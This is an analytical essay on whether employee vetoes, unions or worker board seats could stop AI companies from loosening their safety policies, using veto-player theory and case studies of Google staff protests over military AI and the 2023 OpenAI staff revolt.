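# Employees and Worker Board Seats as a Check on Changes to AI Safety Policies

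## What it would mean for staff to hold a veto

Companies that develop advanced AI publish safety policies, which set out what AI systems they will build, release or sell, and under what safeguards. Governments have begun to require documents of this kind. OpenAI, for instance, aims to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Other rules are voluntary, and the company that wrote them can change them.

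Suppose a company wants to loosen its safety policy so that it can do something the policy forbids or allows only under certain conditions. Who must agree to the change, and does that include employees?

A staff veto could protect commitments like the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and lists the tracked fields as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI could loosen the commitment by raising the bar for High, accepting weaker safeguards as sufficient, or taking a field off the list. The same announcement moved the risk of AI persuasion out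 of the framework and left it to other company rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning with OpenAI's tools. Whether that change loosened OpenAI's policy depends on how strict those other rules are.

### Who approves a change now

Executives and directors normally approve changes to AI safety policies. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with an independent trust. Employees have no vote, but Anthropic promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 of them, to accept anonymous complaints that the company is breaking the policy, and not to use non-disparagement terms to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. The complaint procedure is of little use against a loosening of the policy, because it deals with breaches, and a properly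 approved amendment is not a breach.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations on safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) names the same advisory group and committee. Neither account includes a staff vote, though both concern decisions made under the policy, and amending the policy could follow another route.

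In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who at Anthropic and OpenAI has the power to say no. He named founders, trustees, directors, executives and a safety committee, but did not include a staff ballot. A staff veto would therefore be new at those two companies. His answer does not settle whether it would also be new at Google, Meta or xAI.

### Veto players

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) sets out a political science theory of what happens when a decision needs one more party's consent, and uses it to compare very different governments. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, the rule that stays in force if nobody agrees on a change. In the United States, the president, the House and the Senate are all veto players over legislation, while Britain has one veto player. Tsebelis calls veto players institutional if they owe their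 position to a constitution, and partisan if they owe it to political circumstance, like the parties in a coalition government.

A body holds a veto if a decision cannot go ahead without its agreement. A right to be heard or to receive a report is not enough. Anthropic's board has a veto in this sense, but the company's employees do not.

Tsebelis makes three claims about when change gets harder. All three concern what he calls the winset of the status quo, the set of alternatives that could replace the existing rule because every necessary party prefers them.

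- Change gets harder as veto players are added. A new veto player can strike alternatives out of the winset and cannot put any back, so the set shrinks or stays the same.
- It gets harder as their preferences diverge, since parties that want very different things share few alternatives that all of them like better than the present rule.
- It gets harder as each veto player becomes more united internally. A divided group that decides by majority can form one majority for one proposal and a different majority for another, which gives a skilful proposer more ways through.

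Suppose a company's board would accept any of three changes to its safety policy: allowing the company to release a risky model to everyone, to vetted customers only, or only after an outside test. If staff also had to agree and would accept only the outside test, the company could make only that change. If staff were content with all three, their veto would have no effect. If half the staff preferred vetted customers and the other half preferred the test, executives might need to persuade only a few people to get either version through.

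A veto is also a narrower power than it may sound. Employees with a veto but no right of proposal could refuse a draft but not write one. Tsebelis calls whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal the agenda setter, who picks the version they like best from those the others will accept. Executives would still have that choice, though it matters less as the set of acceptable drafts, called the winset, gets smaller.

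Two qualifications in Tsebelis's footnotes matter more for a company than for a parliament. He writes that, strictly speaking, a veto protects the default outcome, which is usually but not always the status quo. If a safety policy lapsed on a fixed date unless everyone renewed it, a refusal by staff would end the policy. He also assumes that no rational player accepts an outcome it likes less than the status quo, and he sets aside cases in which someone pays the player to accept. Legislatures may seldom face that problem openly, but an employer already pays its staff and could in principle offer them something in return for their agreement.

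A company might want another party to be able to refuse it because a promise is worth more if the promiser cannot easily take it back, an argument from economists that Tsebelis reviews. He cites work by Witold Henisz, who found higher growth and investment where the political system could not change the rules of the economic game. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* applies much the same reasoning to AI companies. It argues that they struggle to make believable promises because nobody inside can enforce them, and that an organised workforce could help executives to be taken seriously even where staff already trust them.

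Tsebelis takes no side on whether stability is good. People who like the status quo will want many veto players, and people who dislike it will want few. In his example, countries with many veto players tend to keep budget deficits at the level they are used to, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland. A staff veto would likewise make a weak safety rule as hard to strengthen as a strong rule would be to weaken, unless its drafters limited the veto to changes that loosen the rules.

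### Leaving and objecting

Employees without a vote can still react in the two ways that the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). For employees, exit means resigning, and voice means staying and trying to fix things through complaint, argument or protest. Hirschman thought exit was powerful but blunt, since management learns that something is wrong but little about what it is. Management learns more from voice, but voice is harder on the employee. It takes time, can bring reprisals, and often works only if many people join in, which tempts each of them to leave it to the others.

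Hirschman later distinguished talk among an organisation's members from complaints to its leaders, and he treated the talk as the groundwork for the complaints. Both are common at AI companies. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that when the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and published his fears about the technology, colleagues remarked in a group chat that he had said what they had all been saying. By then, employees at several companies were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed.

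A credible threat to leave makes executives listen, but actual departures remove critics from the company, and in Hirschman's account the people who leave are often the ones who would have led the protest. If the employees most worried about safety resign over one loosening of safety policy, the staff who vote on whether to veto the next one will be less worried.

How easily people can leave also matters. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later article on Hirschman's theory, argues that leaders respond to dissatisfied members when leaving is easy and when it is impossible, but less so in between. AI researchers differ in how easily they can leave. Rivals compete for the best of them, which makes leaving easier. Pay that vests, meaning that it becomes the employee's own only after a period of service, makes leaving expensive. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports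 that elite researchers have obtained favourable vesting schedules, so the people with the most bargaining power may also be the most free to leave. Less prominent colleagues may well have neither advantage.

### Raising costs, blocking and choosing the deciders

What employees can achieve through exit and voice depends on their power over the decision. Accounts of staff influence tend not to distinguish between three things: giving leaders more to lose from a decision, blocking it, and choosing the people who make it.

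Informal leverage is the power to make loosening a safety policy more damaging for the company, through petitions, publicity, refusals to work and resignations, without any legal right to block it. This leverage can be large. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep top research talent. But a board that wants a loosening badly enough can accept the damage and go ahead. A formally recognised American union would not change that by itself. Astral Codex Ten explains that a union that wins a majority in a secret ballot can compel the company to bargain, but not to agree to anything. Employees may also strike over a safety question that has no bearing on working conditions, but they then lose their legal protection against dismissal.

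Curi goes further and writes that any deal the companies strike with one another or with governments will have to "pass muster with their top scientists". That sounds like a veto, and in Tsebelis's terms it would resemble the partisan kind, which depends on circumstances. A small coalition party, for example, has no constitutional right to refuse a law, but it can bring the government down. The researchers would have similar power only while they are scarce and willing to act together. Astral Codex Ten expects AI to make them less scarce by automating research jobs, perhaps as soon as 2027. The veto would also belong only to a small elite, not to most employees.

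A veto works differently because its holder does not need to frighten anyone. The old rule stands unless the holder agrees to change it. Under a staff-consent rule, a change would take effect only if employees or their elected representatives approved it. The rule would have to specify what they could block. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model that meets the company's own thresholds, under a memorandum with California's attorney general. A body might be able to stop a product but not refuse an amendment to the policy, or the reverse. A veto over amendments also would not prevent executives from reading an unchanged rule more generously. At Anthropic, the officer who runs the policy makes judgment calls on what it means.

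Choosing the people who decide is an even more indirect power. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent trust that the board consults on policy changes, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, while the founders control the vote on the other three. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director of OpenAI's commercial company. Neither arrangement lets the body that chooses directors make the decision itself. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's share prospectus for deferring to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The trust could therefore pick a majority of the directors, and someone other than the board could still make that decision.

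Under the German arrangement, employees elect some of a company's directors. If they elect a third, the other two thirds can outvote them. The worker directors can block a proposal only if it comes before their board, they hold enough seats to deny it the majority it needs, and no tie-breaking vote overrides them.

### What staff would want

None of this settles how employees would use a veto, and there are two rival expectations.

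On one view, staff are the natural people to protect a safety policy because they know the risks and joined for the mission. Curi notes that many of the leading companies began as idealistic research labs, and that some of their researchers have clashed repeatedly with company strategy. Employees also see more than outsiders do, including risk reports that the public gets only in redacted form. An Astral Codex Ten post calls for employees to organise and hold companies to their commitments. It suggests that fear of losing their jobs to automation could draw in researchers who care little about wider dangers.

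The other view is that staff would vote for looser safety policies that executives wanted anyway. Staff own shares, so they gain when the company grows, and it grows by releasing products. Last year's competition for talent drove pay packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi. Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, and The Irish Times reported in September that OpenAI was planning a share offering within a year. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She was talking about the OpenAI Foundation's directors, many of whom also sit on the commercial company's board, but it is not obvious why employees with shares would be immune.

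Reporting from 2026 gives some support to the view of staff as guardians of safety policy. More than 1,000 employees backed a petition for "pacing the frontier", Curi reports, and The Irish Times drew on interviews with a dozen employees across several companies. This shows that a substantial group wants more caution, but people who sign petitions and talk to reporters are probably not typical of their colleagues. We still don't know how a whole workforce, including the sales and product teams, would vote in a secret ballot on a specific amendment with money at stake.

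A veto over every amendment would let employees block stricter safety policies as well as looser ones. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and adopting tougher safeguards, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Employees with such a veto could have refused the stricter version if they had cared more about their shares than about the risks.

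## Google staff and military AI, 2018 to 2026

Google employees have twice campaigned against a contract to supply AI to the Pentagon. In 2018 management gave way and published rules on military AI. In February 2025 Google deleted the pledge on weapons and surveillance that this campaign had produced. When staff campaigned again in 2026, Google signed the contract on the same day that they sent their protest letter. The case shows how staff pressure can create a safety policy and what happened when the company later wanted to loosen it.

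### Project Maven

The Defense Department started Project Maven in April 2017 because its analysts had more drone video than they could watch. Software would flag objects in the footage for a person to review. Google won part of the work that September as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company. The Intercept reported in June 2018 that Google had used the arrangement to conceal its role. Executives played the contract down as a $9 million deal but expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

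Gizmodo and The Intercept made the Maven contract public in March 2018, and thousands of Google employees objected. Google replied that the work was a test on unclassified images, for "non-offensive uses only". Staff then petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*).

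Published signature counts differ mostly because the petition kept growing. *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) gave more than 3,000 in mid-April. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) gave about 4,000 for the same month, and *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (Bloomberg, 2018) gave more than 4,000 at the start of June.

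Management made its first concession in April, when Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told a staff meeting that the company was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them. She also apologised for signing the contract without any. The protest continued, and by mid-May about a dozen employees were resigning over the contract. One told Gizmodo they were "less and less impressed" with how the company treated people's concerns.

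On 1 June Greene told cloud staff that Google would not renew the contract. Six days later Pichai published the AI Principles, in which Google promised not to pursue technologies likely to cause overall harm, and not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

### What the protest won

Staff got Google to leave Maven and adopt a written policy, but no employee had a legal right to either outcome.

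They were also narrower than the petition's demands. Google worked on the contract until it expired in March 2019 rather than cancelling it. Greene had promised not to pursue "similar" Pentagon contracts, according to an email organisers sent to signatories, but nobody had defined "similar". Bloomberg noted that her division was still competing for two much larger Pentagon deals, a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion and an email and office software contract worth $8 billion. Pichai's principles also expressly allowed other work with militaries. Project Maven continued without Google, and Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* mentions reports that the US military has used it for targeting in the Iran war.

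In the same email, the organisers told colleagues to remember, when they examined the principles and how Google would govern them, that "we must ensure that we are not cut out of the process". But management wrote the principles and could rewrite them without the employees' agreement. In the terms of veto player theory, the employees had forced a new status quo but were not veto players over later changes to it.

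For some years staff could at least appeal to Google's own AI principles. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter arguing that military contracts went against those principles. The signatories, about 5% of DeepMind's workforce, asked for a new internal body to keep its technology away from militaries. Months later, Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* reported one employee's complaint that they had received "no meaningful response from leadership". Earlier that year, Google had fired 28 employees who took part in protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government.

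### The 2025 revision

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote a post that defended the change by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as IBTimes UK's *‘Incredibly Ashamed’* (2026) reports. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the decision.

The 2025 revision loosened the policy, since the old text ruled out some work that the new text does not. Employees had no vote on the revision, and this is where a staff-consent rule would have had its effect. When staff fought a particular contract a year later, the policy no longer contained the sentence most useful to them, so they had to argue from the company's values and individual leaders' promises.

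One of those promises dated from 2018, when DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, now Google's former chief scientist, pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In a short version of his resignation essay, posted under the name turntrout, former DeepMind safety researcher Alex Turner quotes Hassabis as claiming that "nothing's changed about our principles" and replies that this is inconsistent with the post of February 2025.

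The staff reaction grew over more than a year. Hundreds signed petitions about military uses of their work, and the Communication Workers Union, which organises DeepMind employees in London, says the dropped commitments led to its membership drive there.

### The classified contract

In December 2025 the Defense Department launched GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that runs on Google's Gemini models and is intended for all department personnel. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to give up contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Google staff feared that their own company would accept the terms Anthropic was resisting.

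More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Dean asking for the same limits on Gemini. Separately, nearly 50 OpenAI and 175 Google employees published a joint letter urging their leaders to stand together and refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. By a later count, more than 900 Google employees had publicly backed Anthropic's limits.

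Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, describes the campaign from inside. He reasoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but might listen if ten irreplaceable people, or perhaps only one, were ready to go. He chose to appeal to Dean, who had signed the 2018 pledge and co-led Gemini. Turner's petition to Dean gathered about 250 signatures within a day or two, and seems to be the letter that the press had reported as having just over 100. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also asked him to stop Google's own deal, but does not believe Dean tried.

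Turner also offered management an alternative, a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and nothing came of it. Meanwhile, senior managers insisted that Google would not sign. This account of private conversations comes from one disappointed campaigner, but the sequence of events matches what outsiders could see.

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that on classified systems Google could not know how the military was using its models or stop a use it objected to. Google signed an agreement for classified work the same day.

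The contract allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". It includes a statement that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that this wording has no legal force, because it describes those uses as unwelcome without making them a breach of contract. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request and gained no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Google described the deal as an extension of an existing agreement and said that it still opposed both uses without appropriate human oversight.

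Signatures on the April letter rose to around 1,000 in the following week, according to a DeepMind researcher cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Management did not change its position, and told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so.

People then began to leave. René Mayrhofer, a director for Android platform security, resigned in June, telling colleagues in a farewell letter that the decision had become "unavoidable". Turner left the same month. Dean had left by early August, though Turner concedes that nothing public ties Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal. In October two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned over military work. Kirsch complained that Google could not veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and had little visibility into them.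 In a statement quoted in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026), Google responded to the October resignations by saying that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process and has safe channels for employees' concerns.

None of these departures is known to have changed the contract, but the opposition lost an organiser when Liguori left. She had helped to stage a demonstration outside the London office in February. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the deal. She later said that petitions had not been enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

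The only gain from her exit was on a different subject, DeepMind's employment terms, which bar researchers for life from criticising the company. She published the terms, and *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company is now looking to amend those clauses retroactively. If it does, her exit will have achieved more than the April letter did, because the next group of objectors will find it easier to speak.

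### Why the results differed

In 2018 Google could satisfy much of the protest by letting a small contract run out. In 2026 staff asked it to turn down a deal it was about to sign and to stay out of classified work altogether. Direct revenue does not seem to explain the difference, since Google had expected $250 million a year from Maven, while Reuters put the 2026 agreements at up to $200 million for each laboratory. But agreeing to the 2026 request meant giving up a whole line of business.

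A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had learned from it to make organising harder. Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. This probably helps explain why the 2026 letter drew about a quarter as many signatures as the 2018 petition, and the DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues did not know the letter existed. But 900 people still took a public position in February, and Turner found 250 signatories almost overnight. Secrecy about the negotiations may have hindered organising more. In 2018 staff had nearly three months to oppose a contract that everyone knew about, whereas in 2026 many learned of the deal only after Google had made it.

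The same former employee blamed layoffs across the industry, and others point to AI taking over engineers' work. Layoffs are a poor explanation at DeepMind, where much of the protest came from. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing people. Fear of punishment for protesting is more likely to have deterred staff. They had seen the Nimbus dismissals, and Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were "scared of retaliation". Google says it has strict policies to prevent retaliation.

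In 2026, Google's management could argue that refusing would not have kept AI off classified networks, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Management could have made a similar argument in 2018. Academics protesting against Maven wrote then that Microsoft and Amazon already held similar Pentagon contracts, but Google still withdrew from Maven.

Government pressure had changed far more. In 2018 a senior defence official called the ambivalence inside Google "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner, so giving in to staff hurt Google's chances in future bids. In 2026 the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by labelling the company a supply chain risk and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic is contesting the label in court. Any executive at Google could see that the company might now lose customers well beyond the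 Pentagon if it refused.

That is probably the strongest outside explanation, but it can't account for the timing. Google dropped its weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic and put Gemini on GenAI.mil two months before the ultimatum, so management already wanted military business when the pressure came. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much each difference mattered. Most likely, staff in 2018 were pressing leaders who were already partly persuaded, since even Dean, the head of AI, had voiced reservations about autonomous weapons, whereas by 2026 they were opposing a decision that management had effectively already made.

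### The union drive at DeepMind

After the contract, some of the London staff turned from petitions to a union, which has legal standing. In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition. This would require Google to bargain with the CWU and a second union, Unite, which would represent the whole London workforce of more than 1,000. One employee told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that leaders had ignored two petitions and given "non-answers" to questions at staff meetings.

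The 98% figure is weak evidence of the whole workforce's views, because only existing union members could vote. Google made the same point when it said there had been "no vote to unionise".

Google rejected voluntary union recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported that the two sides had 20 working days for the talks and could extend that period. If talks fail, the unions can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to impose recognition.

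At the start of December 2026 DeepMind had no recognised union, but a ballot of about 1,200 London employees was approaching. Steinhorn reports that the unions will win recognition if more people vote yes than no, and that the organisers hope over half the office will take part. His account is sympathetic and relies on Liguori and two anonymous supporters of the union. The ballot would be the first evidence of what a whole workforce at a leading AI laboratory wants, rather than just those who sign letters, although employees could just as easily vote for a union because of pay as because of weapons. A third union, Prospect, is also recruiting. Google agreed in November to let Prospect into its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right of access (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

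The members want Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries, restore the pledge it dropped in 2025, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Individual refusals would not protect the policy, since Google could give the work to somebody else. Only an ethics body with the power to reject policy changes would come close to a veto, and the published demands do not include that detail.

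Recognition may not oblige Google to discuss any of this. Management argues that bargaining would cover matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not which contracts the company takes. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also reports that British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions. A recognised union could still make a dispute damaging for Google. DeepMind staff have discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop working on improvements to Gemini but continue the rest of their jobs. Such strikes would again be informal leverage, though better organised than a petition.

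## OpenAI staff against their board, November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees sided with senior managers against the board of the non-profit that controlled the company, whereas Google's employees had campaigned against their managers. The board, whose job was to restrain the company, had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back and the directors resigned. The threat worked. Four days after the dismissal, Altman had his job back and most of those directors were leaving.

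### From dismissal to return

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid" with it. OpenAI's announcement (2023) described the non-profit's board as the governing body for all the company's activities. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, lost his place on the board and resigned as the company's president. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures that day. Four directors remained: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

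The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo obtained by The Washington Post that the decision had nothing to do with OpenAI's safety practices or finances. He attributed it to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. By that night most employees, including Murati, had publicly backed Altman and Brockman. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

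On Monday Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). In a letter released the same day, OpenAI employees told the directors that the board was incapable of overseeing the company, and threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless every director resigned and he and Brockman returned. The letter had more than 500 signatures in an early count (FOX Business, *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*) and soon had more than 700 (South China Morning Post, *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*). Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, also signed and said he deeply regretted his part in the removal.

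Altman was chief executive again by late Tuesday night. Toner and McCauley left the board.

### Why the threat worked

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and investors could not vote them out. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, pointed out during the crisis that the board had no legal obligation to shareholders. Some venture capital funds were looking for grounds to sue, but employees could press the board more directly because it needed a company to govern. One researcher quoted by The Guardian warned that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern".

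Microsoft made that warning believable because almost the whole workforce could move together to a company that already supplied OpenAI with computing power and had just hired its leaders. People who resign in protest usually bear the consequences alone, while the colleagues who stay keep the business running. OpenAI's employees also had other options. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce competing to recruit them.

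The prospect of a move to Microsoft also weakened the directors' best argument. According to the staff letter, the directors had told OpenAI's leadership team that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true if the collapse slowed dangerous work. But if the researchers all went to Microsoft, the work would continue at a corporation where the non-profit had no say, and the directors would have given up their influence over it and achieved very little.

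Nobody knows how many employees would have left. The letter said only that signatories "may choose to" resign, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that the board was prepared to test the threat. The directors also faced pressure from others. Murati had championed Altman's return while she was interim chief executive. Her successor, Shear, threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Sutskever's change of mind left only three directors to defend the decision. Still, the letter probably mattered most, because investors and Microsoft both wanted the company to keep its researchers.

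Nearly everyone at OpenAI, including top executives, asked for the return of a leader who wanted to come back. The support of senior managers is a major difference from Google, where management opposed the 2026 letter.

### The share sale

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were probably weeks away from being able to sell some of their shares. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading an offer to buy them at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the deal was in its final stages and that the dismissal had put it in doubt. The buyers would have paid existing shareholders rather than the company, so a cancellation would have directly affected employees.

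The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, according to The Information. If the 770 employees had sold $1 billion of shares in equal portions, each would have received about $1.3 million. The actual amounts would have varied widely, since other investors could sell too and some employees held much more stock than others.

Staff would have kept their shares if the sale had been cancelled, but those shares could have been worth much less. An earlier sale had valued OpenAI at around $29 billion, according to Sumability's *OpenAI Valued at $80 Billion After Microsoft-Backed Tender Offer*, which summarises a New York Times report. At that valuation, a holding worth $3 million under the Thrive offer would have been worth about $1 million. If nearly everyone had left, it might have been worth almost nothing. Staff who took jobs at Microsoft would still have had a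 salary, but Microsoft might not have replaced their shares.

Carrying out the threat could therefore have cost the signatories a lot of money. Signing made financial sense if the board was likely to give in, and each new signature made that more likely. Plans for the sale resumed once Altman returned, and it later went ahead at a reported valuation of $80 billion.

### Did employees vote against restraint?

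McCauley testified in a 2026 trial that when she joined the board, she had believed OpenAI's structure would help it resist pressure from investors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A board with that purpose must sometimes be willing to put the mission ahead of the business. When the directors said they were willing to do so, employees quoted the remark in their letter as a reason for removing them.

Staff also had reason to think that the pace of release was at issue. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’* that employees had been arguing over safety before the dismissal. Fortune (2023) relayed anonymous claims that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to turn the technology into products. Jason Schloetzer, a corporate governance scholar at Georgetown University, thought that each employee now had to choose between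 a lot of people getting rich and the original mission, and on his reading the more than 700 who sided against the board chose the former.

But employees could fairly reply that nobody had presented them with that choice. The board's public explanation was a single phrase about candour, and SemiAnalysis wrote that the directors had not explained themselves even inside the company. The chief operating officer had told staff "definitively" that safety practices were not the reason. Someone who cared a great deal about safety could have concluded that four people were wrecking the company for no stated reason. An independent review later agreed with the chief operating officer, Stokel-Walker notes, finding that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concerns about AI safety.

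The conduct of two executives who shared the board's complaints supports this second reading. Sutskever had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified in 2026 that he signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati testified that Altman had created chaos and at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*), but she wanted him back because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart. If people with those views supported his return, an ordinary employee's signature is weak evidence that the person trusted Altman or wanted faster releases. Both executives may also have had money at stake, so their conduct does not rule out the financial motive.

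The second reading probably explains more of the signatures, while the share sale helps to explain the urgency. But the dispute had more to do with safety than the staff knew. Toner testified that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, not on a single cause. Some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety checks. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Murati also testified that Altman had misled her about whether a new model needed a safety review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

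A board that can't rely on what the chief executive tells it about safety reviews will struggle to enforce a safety policy. McCauley testified that the directors were not confident they had the information they needed to make decisions, Courthouse News reported. So the directors were trying to protect their ability to oversee the company, but they lost potential supporters by keeping their evidence to themselves.

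These accounts come mostly from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and now a competitor, brought against the company and Altman. Musk's lawyers used the former directors' testimony to support his case, and Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI. The jury ruled on Musk's claims, not on whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

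### Pressure to sign

More than 95% of employees eventually signed, so fewer than 40 did not. Those who signed may have done so out of strong conviction, but also because refusing was uncomfortable.

Fudzilla quotes a Washington Post report in which people identified as current employees described "intense peer pressure" to sign the letter. Some of them were posting on Blind, an anonymous app that requires a work email address to join. The Daily Beast, drawing on the same report, adds that experienced employees had a financial motive. Anonymous posts cannot show how common the pressure was, and people who felt none had little reason to write about it.

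Toner said in 2024, according to Quartz, that staff were afraid to go against Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. She had lost her board seat in the dispute, so she was not a neutral witness. But the fear would have been reasonable even if Altman had never punished anyone, because he was likely to return, and anyone who had not signed the letter would then be working for him. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup". If those reports were accurate, staff were hearing one side's account from people they knew while the board stayed silent.

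### Removing directors and blocking amendments

A rule requiring staff consent to safety policy changes would not have given OpenAI's employees a say in Altman's dismissal, because dismissing a chief executive does not change a safety policy. Even with a veto over every policy amendment, they would still have needed to threaten a walkout to get him back.

The power the employees used was closer to a parliament's vote of no confidence than to a veto. It reached further, because new directors would make many other decisions, but it was much less precise. The letter demanded both Altman's return and the directors' resignations, so employees who wanted him back but valued the old board's caution had no way to say so.

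The two powers can also push safety policy in opposite directions. A staff veto makes existing rules harder to change, whereas the revolt changed only who sat on the board. If the new directors agreed with the executives more often than the old ones had, the revolt made safety policies easier to loosen. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She left at the end of 2024, after the company disbanded her team. Her worry is one former employee's impression and does not show that the new board loosened any safety policy.

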